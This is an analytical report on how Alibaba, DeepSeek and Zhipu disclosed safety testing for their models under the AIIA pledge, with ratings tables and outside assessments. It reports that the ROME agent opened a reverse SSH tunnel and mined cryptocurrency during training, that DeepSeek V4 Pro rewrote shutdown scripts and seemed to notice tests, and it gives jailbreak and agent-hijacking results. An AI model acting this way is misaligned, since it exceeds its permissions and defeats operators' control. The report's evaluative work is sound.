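Alibaba signed only the AIIA pledge, so it never promised to publish a safety framework or thresholds for Qwen. The pledge does commit it to red-teaming models before release, setting risk baselines, taking appropriate safety measures when publishing weights, and telling the public about potential risks. Alibaba also took part in the industry's July 2025 disclosures, which did not cover the risks of particular models.

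The Future of Life Institute found no tests of dangerous capabilities for Qwen 3.5 Max, Alibaba's flagship model in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's most revealing disclosure is that ROME, an experimental agent, started mining cryptocurrency during its training.

### From Qwen2.5 to Qwen4-Max

Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models in September 2024 and published their technical report in December, the month it signed the pledge. The promise to red-team before release therefore came too late for those models, although it covered any later updates. Qwen3 followed in April 2025, four months after Alibaba signed.

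By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba had withheld the weights of Qwen 3.5 Max but published those of less capable models in the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series. Qwen4-Max, whose weights are also closed, therefore seems to continue a policy that Alibaba had already applied to at least one Max model. Stan presents the closed weights as a departure from earlier flagships, which can't be true of all of them.

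The next flagship was Qwen3.8. *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic's Fable 5* (Feng, 2026) reported on 19 July that the model had 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026). If customers could already use the preview, it counted as a release, and Alibaba should have finished its red-teaming by July.

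Qwen4-Max came out in November with the same number of parameters. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that it scored near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model can become riskier without getting larger. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was much better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 without a new base model, and Alibaba could have made a similar jump.

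Keeping the weights closed is a substantial safety measure because Alibaba keeps control of the model even though anyone can buy access to it. According to Stan, access costs $1.50 per million input tokens (short pieces of text). Closed weights also protect the company's revenue, so outsiders can't infer from them that Alibaba found something dangerous. A closed model falls outside only one of the four promises, the one about open releases, so Alibaba still has to red-team it and tell the public about its risks.

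### What outsiders could learn about Qwen 3.5 Max

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute checked whether developers had reported testing their flagship models in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and misalignment, and manipulation. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and scheming means that it hides this from them. The entry for Qwen 3.5 Max is "Not Mentioned" in all five areas.

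These entries are fairly good evidence that Alibaba had published no frontier risk results for Qwen 3.5 Max by 3 June 2026, because the institute's standard for recording results was not demanding. In the cyber row, it recorded Zhipu's CyberGym score for GLM-5 while noting that Zhipu had not presented the score as part of a risk assessment. It would presumably have recorded a similar score for Qwen 3.5 Max if it had found one.

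"Not Mentioned" is ambiguous, though, because the institute links to a system card or report for six of the nine models it examined, but not for Qwen 3.5 Max. Alibaba may have published a detailed report that doesn't cover these dangers, or there may have been no such report to check. The public learns equally little about frontier risk either way, but a detailed report that omits the subject would reflect worse on the company, since somebody would have had to leave it out.

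In the same index, a developer could get a better grade than Alibaba for risk assessment by publishing only a little. xAI received a D- and Alibaba an F, although xAI's overall score was lower. In its card for Grok 4.1, xAI reported results from two cyber benchmarks and concluded that the model was well below human experts. It also reported that the model had become more deceptive and more manipulative. One of the institute's reviewers still saw "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment. On this reference's scale, xAI's cyber results would be enough for level 3.

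The institute also found no public mention of outside testing before the release of Qwen 3.5 Max, and no public programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws in how Alibaba's models behave. Alibaba had not explained how it would draw out abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary use. The AIIA pledge doesn't require any of these practices by name, but it does require red-teaming, and they are some of the usual ways to do it. A company that used them could easily show that it had kept its promise.

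Alibaba may have tested the model thoroughly and kept the results private. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice using public evidence, and suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with regulators through other channels. This defence is reasonable for content security, where regulators expect companies to test, but less convincing for biological weapons or loss of control, because no national standard in force explicitly requires companies to test for either.

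Alibaba also did not answer the institute's survey. Zhipu's answer, though unflattering, gave the public some information about its practice on independent testing, while Alibaba's practice remains unknown.

#### The open models

The smaller models are more relevant to the pledge's clause on open releases. The Future of Life Institute reported that the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series had no tamper-resistant safeguards, which are protections that survive retraining. It reported the same for open models from Meta and xAI, so Alibaba is not unusual in this respect.

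"Appropriate" measures don't have to be tamper-resistant. Releasing only the less capable models is also a measure, and probably a more reliable one than any refusal training. Its value depends on how much less capable the released models are and on whether Alibaba checked that they were safe enough. A flagship's test results wouldn't show that, because a smaller model may have different skills and weaker refusals. Alibaba would need to report results for the models people can download, including the smaller Qwen4 models it plans to release next.

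### Long-running agents as a selling point

The launch of Qwen3.8-Max included a demonstration with some bearing on loss of control. Alibaba said the model could work for long periods "without human intervention", according to Xinhua. The company asked it to build a "self-evolving" framework for AI agents from scratch. The model set up a cycle in which it wrote code, tested it, previewed the result and read the logs, and it used feedback from users and its own test data to decide what to change. The resulting program, oh-my-cli, is now public on GitHub.

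This demonstration involved long independent work and improving an AI system, two abilities that developers test when they assess whether a model might escape human control or speed up AI research. However, the framework that evolved was the software around a model, not the model's weights, so the demonstration is not evidence that Qwen3.8-Max can train its successor.

The demonstration doesn't count as a frontier risk result either, because Alibaba presented it as an achievement and did not relate it to a danger. It shows that the model can finish a long task, but a customer leaving it running overnight would also want to know what else it might do. Alibaba could usefully have tested whether the model stayed within its instructions while nobody was watching, for example by giving it access to credentials it didn't need and reporting how often it used them.

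The cyber results for Qwen3.8-Max come from Zhipu, a rival developer, which produced them for a comparison on the GLM-5.3 model card. Because Alibaba did not produce these results, they do not raise its disclosure level.

### Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba published in 2025, is a family of filter models that label a user's prompt or a model's answer as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its categories include violence, sexual content, self-harm and politically sensitive topics. Most of these categories are closer to content security than to frontier risk, although a request for help with a weapon could fall under violence.

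A filter's report measures how often its labels are correct. If, for example, Qwen3Guard recognised 95% of dangerous questions about viruses, a company running a chatbot would learn that about one in twenty would get past the filter, but not how much Qwen3's reply would help an attacker.

Publishing the filter therefore reveals nothing about the main model's capabilities. Even a test of Qwen3 and the filter together would reach only level 2, because it would measure how acceptable the answers are.

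Qwen3Guard deserves more credit as a safety measure. Many businesses download Qwen to run their own services and lack the staff to build a filter. Qwen3Guard gives them one, which is a sensible response to the pledge's clause on open releases. It helps against malicious users of those services, who can't switch the filter off, but not against an attacker who runs the weights on their own hardware.

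The "controversial" label lets each business decide whether to block borderline material, which is practical because a children's tutor and a crime novelist need different rules. But the public can't tell from the filter what Alibaba's own baseline is. There is much less reason to leave the choice to customers when the material would help with mass-casualty weapons.

### The remark about misalignment

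The Future of Life Institute's summary credits Alibaba with "more transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity than its peers". This is surprising because the same index has no misalignment result for Qwen 3.5 Max. The most likely explanation is that the two passages concern different models. The praise also appears in the chapter on current harms, where the evidence on Alibaba includes a detailed account of the ROME incident.

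ROME is an agent with 30 billion parameters. According to the institute's summary, Alibaba was training it by reinforcement learning when the agent began probing internal networks without being instructed to. It opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a network that can let outsiders in past the firewall, from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an external address. It also diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The research team did not notice at first. A firewall flagged a burst of security violations, and the suspicious traffic kept coinciding with particular training episodes. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba later described the episode in a 2025 paper about the system they use to train agents.

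The researchers made a valuable disclosure of embarrassing behaviour that outsiders would probably never have heard about otherwise. Nobody had set up a test, so there was none for the agent to recognise. The disclosure also fits the pledge's sixth commitment unusually well, because it shares a finding about the risks of autonomous agents.

It is much weaker as a disclosure about Qwen. Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max have 80 times as many parameters as ROME and were trained differently, so they might be more or less likely to do something similar. The institute's account also doesn't report how often the agent misbehaved. An agent that misbehaves in one training episode in a million is a different problem from one that misbehaves in one in ten, and a proper evaluation would report the number of episodes, the number of violations and whether changes to the training stopped them.

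The comparison with "peers" is plausible if they are Zhipu and DeepSeek, for which the institute also recorded no misalignment results, but not if they include Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports on planned tests of the model that customers use. The model was slightly more misaligned than its predecessors in internal tests, and Apollo Research examined it separately.

Like some other AI companies, Alibaba publishes neither its chatbots' system prompts nor a specification of how its models should behave. ROME's cryptocurrency mining was clearly misbehavior even without a specification. In subtler cases, such as an agent deleting a file to finish a job faster, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the model had misbehaved or done what Alibaba intended.

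#### How Alibaba responded

Reviewers said Alibaba had "properly addressed" the incident, but some of the evidence they saw may have been about another company. The institute printed survey answers under Alibaba's name that described an emergency plan, a duty roster, a drill within the past year and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. Yet it states elsewhere that Alibaba did not return a survey.

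The answers may be Zhipu's, though this is only a guess. Zhipu did return the survey, its entry comes directly before Alibaba's, and the institute praises Zhipu's incident response in the summary. Until somebody resolves the contradiction, the answers should not count as Alibaba's disclosures. That leaves the firewall's detection and the researchers' published account. Both are to Alibaba's credit, but neither shows that the company has a plan for a similar incident with a model that customers already have.

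### Two layers of safety work

The index also describes Alibaba as having a "two-layered safety strategy", with one layer in the team that makes Qwen and the other in the company's security team. This division makes sense because the people who train a model are best placed to change its behaviour, while a separate security team can watch the network and has less interest in an early launch. In the ROME incident, for example, network security caught something the researchers had missed.

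The Future of Life Institute's evidence on safety frameworks gives the name, purpose and size of Zhipu's safety team, which has more than ten technical staff. The corresponding entry for Alibaba is "Not applicable". Reviewers nevertheless raised both companies' grades slightly, to a D-, for having dedicated safety teams.

Having two teams helps to meet the pledge's first commitment, which calls for specialist teams to assess risk. It matters more whether the security team can delay a Qwen release when the two disagree, because if it can only advise, the Qwen team is still judging its own work. The public would learn more from a description of who decides, and of the risk baselines they apply, than from the number of layers. The compliance baselines that CAICT has attributed to Alibaba don't establish how much help with a cyberattack would be too much.

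### Disclosure levels of the Qwen releases

The evidence supports an upper limit for one flagship and no firm level for the others.

| Release | Date | Evidence about safety disclosure | Disclosure level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024; report in December | No settled finding | Not rated |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Separate filter models, Qwen3Guard; no settled finding on the main models' documents | Not rated |
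| Qwen 3.5 Max | First half of 2026 | No reported tests in five areas of frontier risk, according to the Future of Life Institute | No higher than 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | A demonstration of long independent work, presented as a strength | Not rated |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Press reports of stronger safeguards | Not rated |

As with the GLM models, "not rated" is different from zero, because news reports and summaries can't replace a check of the full documents.

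Qwen 3.5 Max could be at level 0, 1 or 2, depending on what Alibaba published about refusals and content. It cannot be higher because the institute searched specifically for the kind of result that level 3 requires and did not find one. The safeguards reported for Qwen4-Max would support level 1 if Alibaba described them in its own launch documents. For a higher level, Alibaba would also have to report how well they work.

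The ROME paper doesn't change any of these ratings because it documents a different model. On its own, it would be borderline for level 3. It reports a dangerous propensity and makes the risk clear, but its evidence comes from an accident rather than a test. A short evaluation of the same behaviour in Qwen4-Max would remove the doubt.

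## What DeepSeek published with its releases

Like Alibaba, DeepSeek signed only the AIIA pledge and never promised to publish a safety framework or thresholds. It published its own most detailed safety results in September 2025, in a *Nature* paper on its R1 model. The results measure how often R1 gave harmful answers, but not what it could help an attacker do. In November 2026, Concordia AI published results on frontier risk in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek paid for.

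### V3 and the first version of the R1 paper

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, the month it signed the pledge, and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it on the same base model as V3.

The preprint released with R1 had no safety evaluation. This omission alone did not break the pledge, because DeepSeek could have met a minimal reading of Commitment V elsewhere, such as in its terms of use or its public statement on its models' principles, training methods and risks. A general warning in either place would support level 1 on the disclosure scale.

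### The safety evaluation in Nature

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has an ethics statement and a long safety report in its supplement. The statement warns that an attacker could use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, to obtain plans for making explosives. It adds that R1's better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that people can retrain a public model in ways that weaken its protections.

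The paper also describes the safety training. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a second model that scored R1's answers. DeepSeek used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because the researchers found that R1 might learn to exploit the scoring if they used it for longer.

#### The risk control system

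Most of the tests compare R1 with and without the "risk control system" that DeepSeek uses on its own service. The system checks each user's query against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a prompt that sets out eleven safety standards. V3 judges whether R1's answer breaks any of them, and the system uses that judgment to decide whether to retract the answer.

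The standards cover profanity, lottery predictions, medical advice, compliance with local policies, hacking and the manufacture of weapons or controlled biochemicals. Most of these concern content security, and a few touch on frontier risk. The keyword step is a weak point because a dangerous request that contains none of the listed words would apparently never reach V3.

The R1 download doesn't include this system, but DeepSeek published the full review prompt in the paper and recommended that developers who offer R1 as a service build something similar. Like Qwen3Guard, this helps businesses but doesn't stop an attacker who runs the model privately.

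#### Six public benchmarks

DeepSeek compared its models with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on six public safety benchmarks. The benchmarks cover subjects such as discrimination, self-harm, fraud, child abuse and insults, and one also checks whether a model refuses harmless questions. DeepSeek ran two of them itself and took the other scores from HELM, a Stanford evaluation platform.

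With risk control, R1 averaged 95.0%, close to Qwen2.5 (95.3%) and Claude (94.6%) and ahead of o1 (93.6%) and GPT-4o (92.2%). V3 did best, with 96.3%. Without risk control, R1's average was 85.9%.

That drop comes entirely from one benchmark, HarmBench, on which R1 scored 89.3% with risk control and 35.0% without it. The paper gives only one score for R1 on each of the other five benchmarks, so the lower average probably understates how much R1 depends on the risk control system.

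Guo and colleagues attribute the poor HarmBench result to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". This can only be part of the explanation, because copyright is one of four areas in HarmBench and R1 alone failed on 65% of the test. The score rose to 58.0% when R1's reasoning was hidden, which suggests the reasoning often contained material the final answer left out.

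#### DeepSeek's own test questions

The in-house test has four categories (discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethics) with 28 subcategories. DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each subcategory and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. A version of GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample.

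The jailbreak test attached the same questions to prompts drawn at random from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks.

| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Refused, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Refused, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
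| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

On plain questions, R1 without risk control gave the highest share of unsafe answers. With risk control, its share was slightly lower than Claude's and o1's, but it refused far more often than Claude.

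The paper says that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. That is fair for the version with risk control, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of them, but not for R1 alone. Without risk control, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9%, more than any other model in the comparison, and this is the version people get when they download the weights.

DeepSeek also translated the questions into 50 languages, using only a sample for the less common ones, which produced a set of 9,330. A model earned five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. R1 earned 85.9% of the possible points with risk control and 74.2% without it, while Claude earned 88.3%. Without risk control, R1 still earned at least 60% in every language, so it had no obvious gap that an attacker could exploit by switching languages.

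#### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaks were the most serious problem, raising R1's share of unsafe answers from about a quarter to 85.9%. With risk control, the share fell under jailbreaks because the system refused almost everything. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, found a similar problem with jailbreaks in R1-0528, a later version.

Guo and colleagues write that open models face more severe jailbreak problems because people who run them locally have no risk control system. tech360.tv's *DeepSeek Warns of AI Model ‘Jailbreak’ Risks* (2025), a rewrite of a South China Morning Post story, named R1 and Qwen2.5 as the most vulnerable models. The figures don't support this for Qwen2.5, which gave slightly fewer unsafe answers under attack than GPT-4o, a closed model. Openness doesn't explain much of R1's result, because V3 is also open, shares R1's base model and did far better on its own. R1's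 later training or its long written reasoning seems a likelier cause.

DeepSeek still deserves credit for publishing the 85.9% figure. The figure gave businesses a clear reason not to offer R1 to the public without a filter, which is the kind of information about potential risks that Commitment V calls for.

#### Frontier risks

None of these tests measures a frontier risk. The in-house questions include some on terrorism and attacks on computer networks, but the grader judged only whether each answer was acceptable, not whether a plan would work. DeepSeek states in the ethics statement that reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable, but it published no measurement of that capability. The evaluation therefore puts R1 at level 2.

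The paper is also poor evidence that DeepSeek red-teamed R1 before releasing it. The researchers recorded the HELM scores in April 2025, three months after the release, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, also after R1. DeepSeek may have run its in-house questions earlier, but the paper doesn't date that test.

### What peer review changed

The journal version includes a safety evaluation that the preprint lacked, so peer review very probably contributed to its addition. Fang Liang, an expert member of the AIIA, told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek's paper gave more "granular" details of the company's testing. According to tech360.tv, he thought such recognition might encourage other Chinese companies to be more open about safety, "as long as companies want to get their work published in world-leading journals".

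His condition matters because companies can release a model without publishing in a journal. DeepSeek's next major technical report suggests that the habit did not last. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes preview versions of two models, V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4 Flash with 284 billion. Its table of contents has headings for architecture, computing infrastructure, training, standard benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, white-collar work and coding agents, but none for safety. The report could still mention safety under another heading, such as the one on limitations.

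DeepSeek published less about V4's dangers than a journal had effectively required it to publish about R1's, even though V4 was the stronger model and there was more reason to report on its dangers. DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro's reasoning trailed the best models by three to six months, and NIST judged V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then.

DeepSeek also released several updates between R1 and V4, including R1-0528, V3.1 and V3.2. The Nature results can't replace tests of these versions. In its short public summary of V3.2, DeepSeek promotes the model's reasoning, tool use and gold-medal results in mathematics and programming contests.

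DeepSeek's documentation also has a gap on training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosure of both public datasets and web crawling. Without a description of the data, outsiders have little chance of learning whether DeepSeek filters out dangerous material before training.

### Reports of internal tests for frontier risks

In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Chang and Hsiao write in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, that the scope and timing of the evaluation were unavailable, and that DeepSeek could not be reached for comment. According to a repost on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the tests focused on self-replication,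 in which a model copies itself to other machines, and on the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

These accounts all seem to come from one newspaper, so they don't confirm each other. The story is still plausible, because DeepSeek had the staff to run such tests and paid an outside group to run similar ones a year later.

If the report is true, the tests could satisfy Commitment II, which lets a company keep its red-teaming results private. But the commitment calls for red-teaming before each release or update, and nobody has said which model DeepSeek tested or when. A test of R1 in the summer of 2025 would have come after the model's release, though it might have informed the next version.

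Whether DeepSeek's silence satisfied Commitment V depends on what the tests found. If its models could barely copy a file without help, the company had no new risk to report. If a model had copied itself to another machine and kept running there, DeepSeek should have told the public, at least in general terms. The second case is plausible because the Shanghai AI Laboratory had singled out two DeepSeek models in its own warning about self-replication. Because the results are unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek kept this part of the pledge.

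Sarah Sun, who heads the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, offered a commercial explanation for the silence. American companies publish risk assessments partly to support their fundraising, whereas a Chinese company that calls its own model risky may have trouble with regulators and investors. The motive is believable, but the pledge makes no exception for it. The reaction to the Nature paper also suggests that the danger to a company's reputation may be smaller than executives fear. The Chinese public celebrated the paper despite its alarming jailbreak result, mainly because DeepSeek had made the journal's cover.

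The reported tests don't affect DeepSeek's disclosure level, because an anonymous account in a newspaper isn't company documentation, and this one gives no results. Any entry DeepSeek made in the AIIA's July 2025 disclosures doesn't change the level either, since no public account of that exercise mentions a frontier risk result.

### The commissioned test of V4 Pro

DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro, version 0813, on 12 August 2026, according to China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026). Concordia AI's assessment of it followed in late November. Stan reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) that DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings. Concordia AI adds that the two sides fixed the payment in advance and that it did not depend on the outcome.

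The assessment covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the August version with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the August version's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas.

| Risk | Main finding on V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit flaws; cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
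| Biological | Beats human baselines on some tests; may help with laboratory problems and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemical | Substantial knowledge, but not the strongest model in the comparison |
| Manipulation | Covert attempts are easier to spot than the April version's; avoids harmful persuasion less often than other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

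These are full frontier risk results. Concordia AI checked for refusals that might have hidden the model's capabilities, and tested it with and without extra guardrails. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points. As DeepSeek found with R1, much of the protection came from outside the model's weights.

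V4 Pro often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, particularly in the tests of shutdown resistance, so the 40% shutdown figure may be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use.

The larger limitation is that Concordia AI tested the model only through an API, so it measured what an attacker can do with prompts but not what the model can do after someone retrains the weights to remove refusals. DeepSeek itself described that danger in the Nature paper.

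#### Timing

The pledge calls for red-teaming before a release, but these results came out about fifteen weeks after it. DeepSeek may have done its own tests in time, but Concordia AI's findings came too late for a business choosing a model in August or for anyone deciding whether it was safe to publish the weights. By contrast, in November Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan.

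By the time the assessment appeared, DeepSeek (2026) had already announced, in its release post for V4.1 Flash, that it would send all API requests for V4 Pro to the new model from 14 September. The assessment is now most relevant to people who run V4 Pro themselves or buy it from another host, and who may well be using it without guardrails.

### V4.1 Flash

DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026. The model has 552 billion parameters, about a third as many as V4 Pro, and DeepSeek wrote that it performed better than V4 Pro, ran faster and cost less. The company also gave it more reinforcement learning than before. Because it is a different and apparently stronger model, Concordia AI's results for V4 Pro can't show that V4.1 Flash is safe.

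The release post covers the model's design, benchmark scores, memory use, prices and download links, but not safety. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), opens with long sections on architecture and infrastructure, and it isn't clear from these whether DeepSeek reports any safety results later. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested the October update without funding or special access from DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), so those results don't count as the company's disclosure.

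DeepSeek published the weights, including those for the October update, under the MIT licence. Unlike Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3, it has no security review for large hosts. DeepSeek's post asks companies with about 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch if they want to deploy the model on a large scale, but the stated aim is to spread the model more widely. The announcement describes no safety measures for this open release, although Commitment I requires "appropriate" ones.

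### A plan to restrict access

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would set criteria for restricting public access to its flagship models, according to The News International's *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026). The plan could matter more than anything in its earlier documentation. Criteria for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish would work much like the thresholds in the Seoul commitments and go well beyond the baselines in the AIIA pledge.

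So far this is only a plan to write criteria. The plan's value will depend on whether DeepSeek publishes the criteria, how it tests models against them and whether it does so before release. The word "flagship" could also leave a gap. V4.1 Flash outperformed the previous flagship despite being the smallest model in its series, so a rule based on a model's place in the product range might miss a dangerous model.

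### Disclosure levels of the DeepSeek releases

V4 Pro reaches level 3 because DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, which on this scale counts as the developer's own disclosure.

| Release | Date | Evidence about safety disclosure | Disclosure level |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | Content and jailbreak results in the later R1 paper | 2, since September 2025 |
| R1, preprint alone | January 2025 | No safety evaluation | No higher than 1 |
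| R1, with the Nature paper | September 2025 | Six benchmarks, in-house questions and jailbreak tests; no frontier risk test | 2 |
| R1-0528, V3.1 and V3.2 | 2025 | No settled finding | Not rated |
| V4 Pro, April and August versions | 2026 | No safety heading in the technical report; commissioned results on five risks, without a threshold | 3, since November 2026 |
| V4 Flash, V4.1 Flash and its October update | April to October 2026 | No safety content in the V4.1 Flash release post; no settled finding on the full documents | Not rated |

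The April version of V4 Pro has the same rating because Concordia AI tested it for comparison in the same assessment. Concordia AI also included GLM-5.3 in the comparison, but Zhipu did not commission the work, so GLM-5.3's own rating still covers only cyber risk.

Neither version of V4 Pro reaches level 4. Concordia AI could measure how often the model resisted shutdown, but only DeepSeek could say what rate would have stopped the release, and it had stated no such limit when it published the weights. The assessment is on Concordia AI's website, so a programmer downloading V4 Pro might never see it. DeepSeek could easily fix this by adding a link and a short summary to the model card.

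## What outside testers found in the same models

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 without any cyber results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, finished an assessment 22 days later, using the weights Zhipu had put online. Zhipu had the model first and knew it better, so it could presumably have produced similar results before the release.

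CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) records that Zhipu had reported no benchmark results on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards, so GLM-5.2 can't have reached level 3 on the disclosure scale for cyber risk at its release. It probably didn't reach level 2 either, unless Zhipu published content security results that CAISI didn't count as a safeguards benchmark.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI combines many benchmarks into one score by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving the task. CAISI finds the values of θ that best fit the results, and fits cyber tasks separately.

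By this method, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Its cyber capability was close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but well behind the best closed American models.

| Model | ExploitBench (building attacks from known browser flaws) | CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) |
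|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No score | 32%, estimated from part of the test |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August, it gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24.4%, three points above CAISI's figure. CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in its own software, which may explain the difference. The two results are close enough to suggest that both were sound. Zhipu's score also shows that it was able to run the test, so it is unclear why it didn't publish a score in June.

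#### Refusals

CAISI's safeguard tests show that a refusal rate can be misleading. The testers first gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. It then refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which call for a working attack but don't include a criminal motive. If Zhipu had published only the first result, readers might have concluded that the model was unlikely to help an attacker.

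GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. This is a level 2 measurement because CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and a detailed answer could be useless to someone trying to grow a virus.

GLM-5.2 did better on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document for an AI agent to read and carry out. None of 31 publicly available attacks worked. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open models against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it, though not as long as the closed American models. Zhipu could have advertised this result, so hiding bad news can't fully explain its silence on safety tests.

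GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on a TechCrunch report. Dual-use biology can serve either medicine or weapons. SaferAI put the model's capabilities in both areas only a few months behind those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

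The two assessments conflict less than they appear to, because SaferAI's cyber tasks were probably closer to CAISI's ten exploitation tasks than to its thirty openly malicious requests. The comparison with Claude is less reliable, because Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. Any claim about how far GLM-5.2 trails Claude on that benchmark must therefore rely on partial results or on someone else's results.

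Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A slightly weaker model that helps everyone may be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses most attackers. The Next Web adds that Zhipu didn't answer TechCrunch's questions and published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The missing framework is consistent with what Zhipu had told the Future of Life Institute that spring.

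#### British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar level of cyber skill with different tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a security expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, including Claude Opus 4.6, at every level.

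The institute also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack without help on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The simulated network had no defenders to notice the intrusion, so a real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack.

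### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) evaluated the first version of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the gap appeared to be only about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of its questions had never been public, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained the model on them.

Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding skill between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

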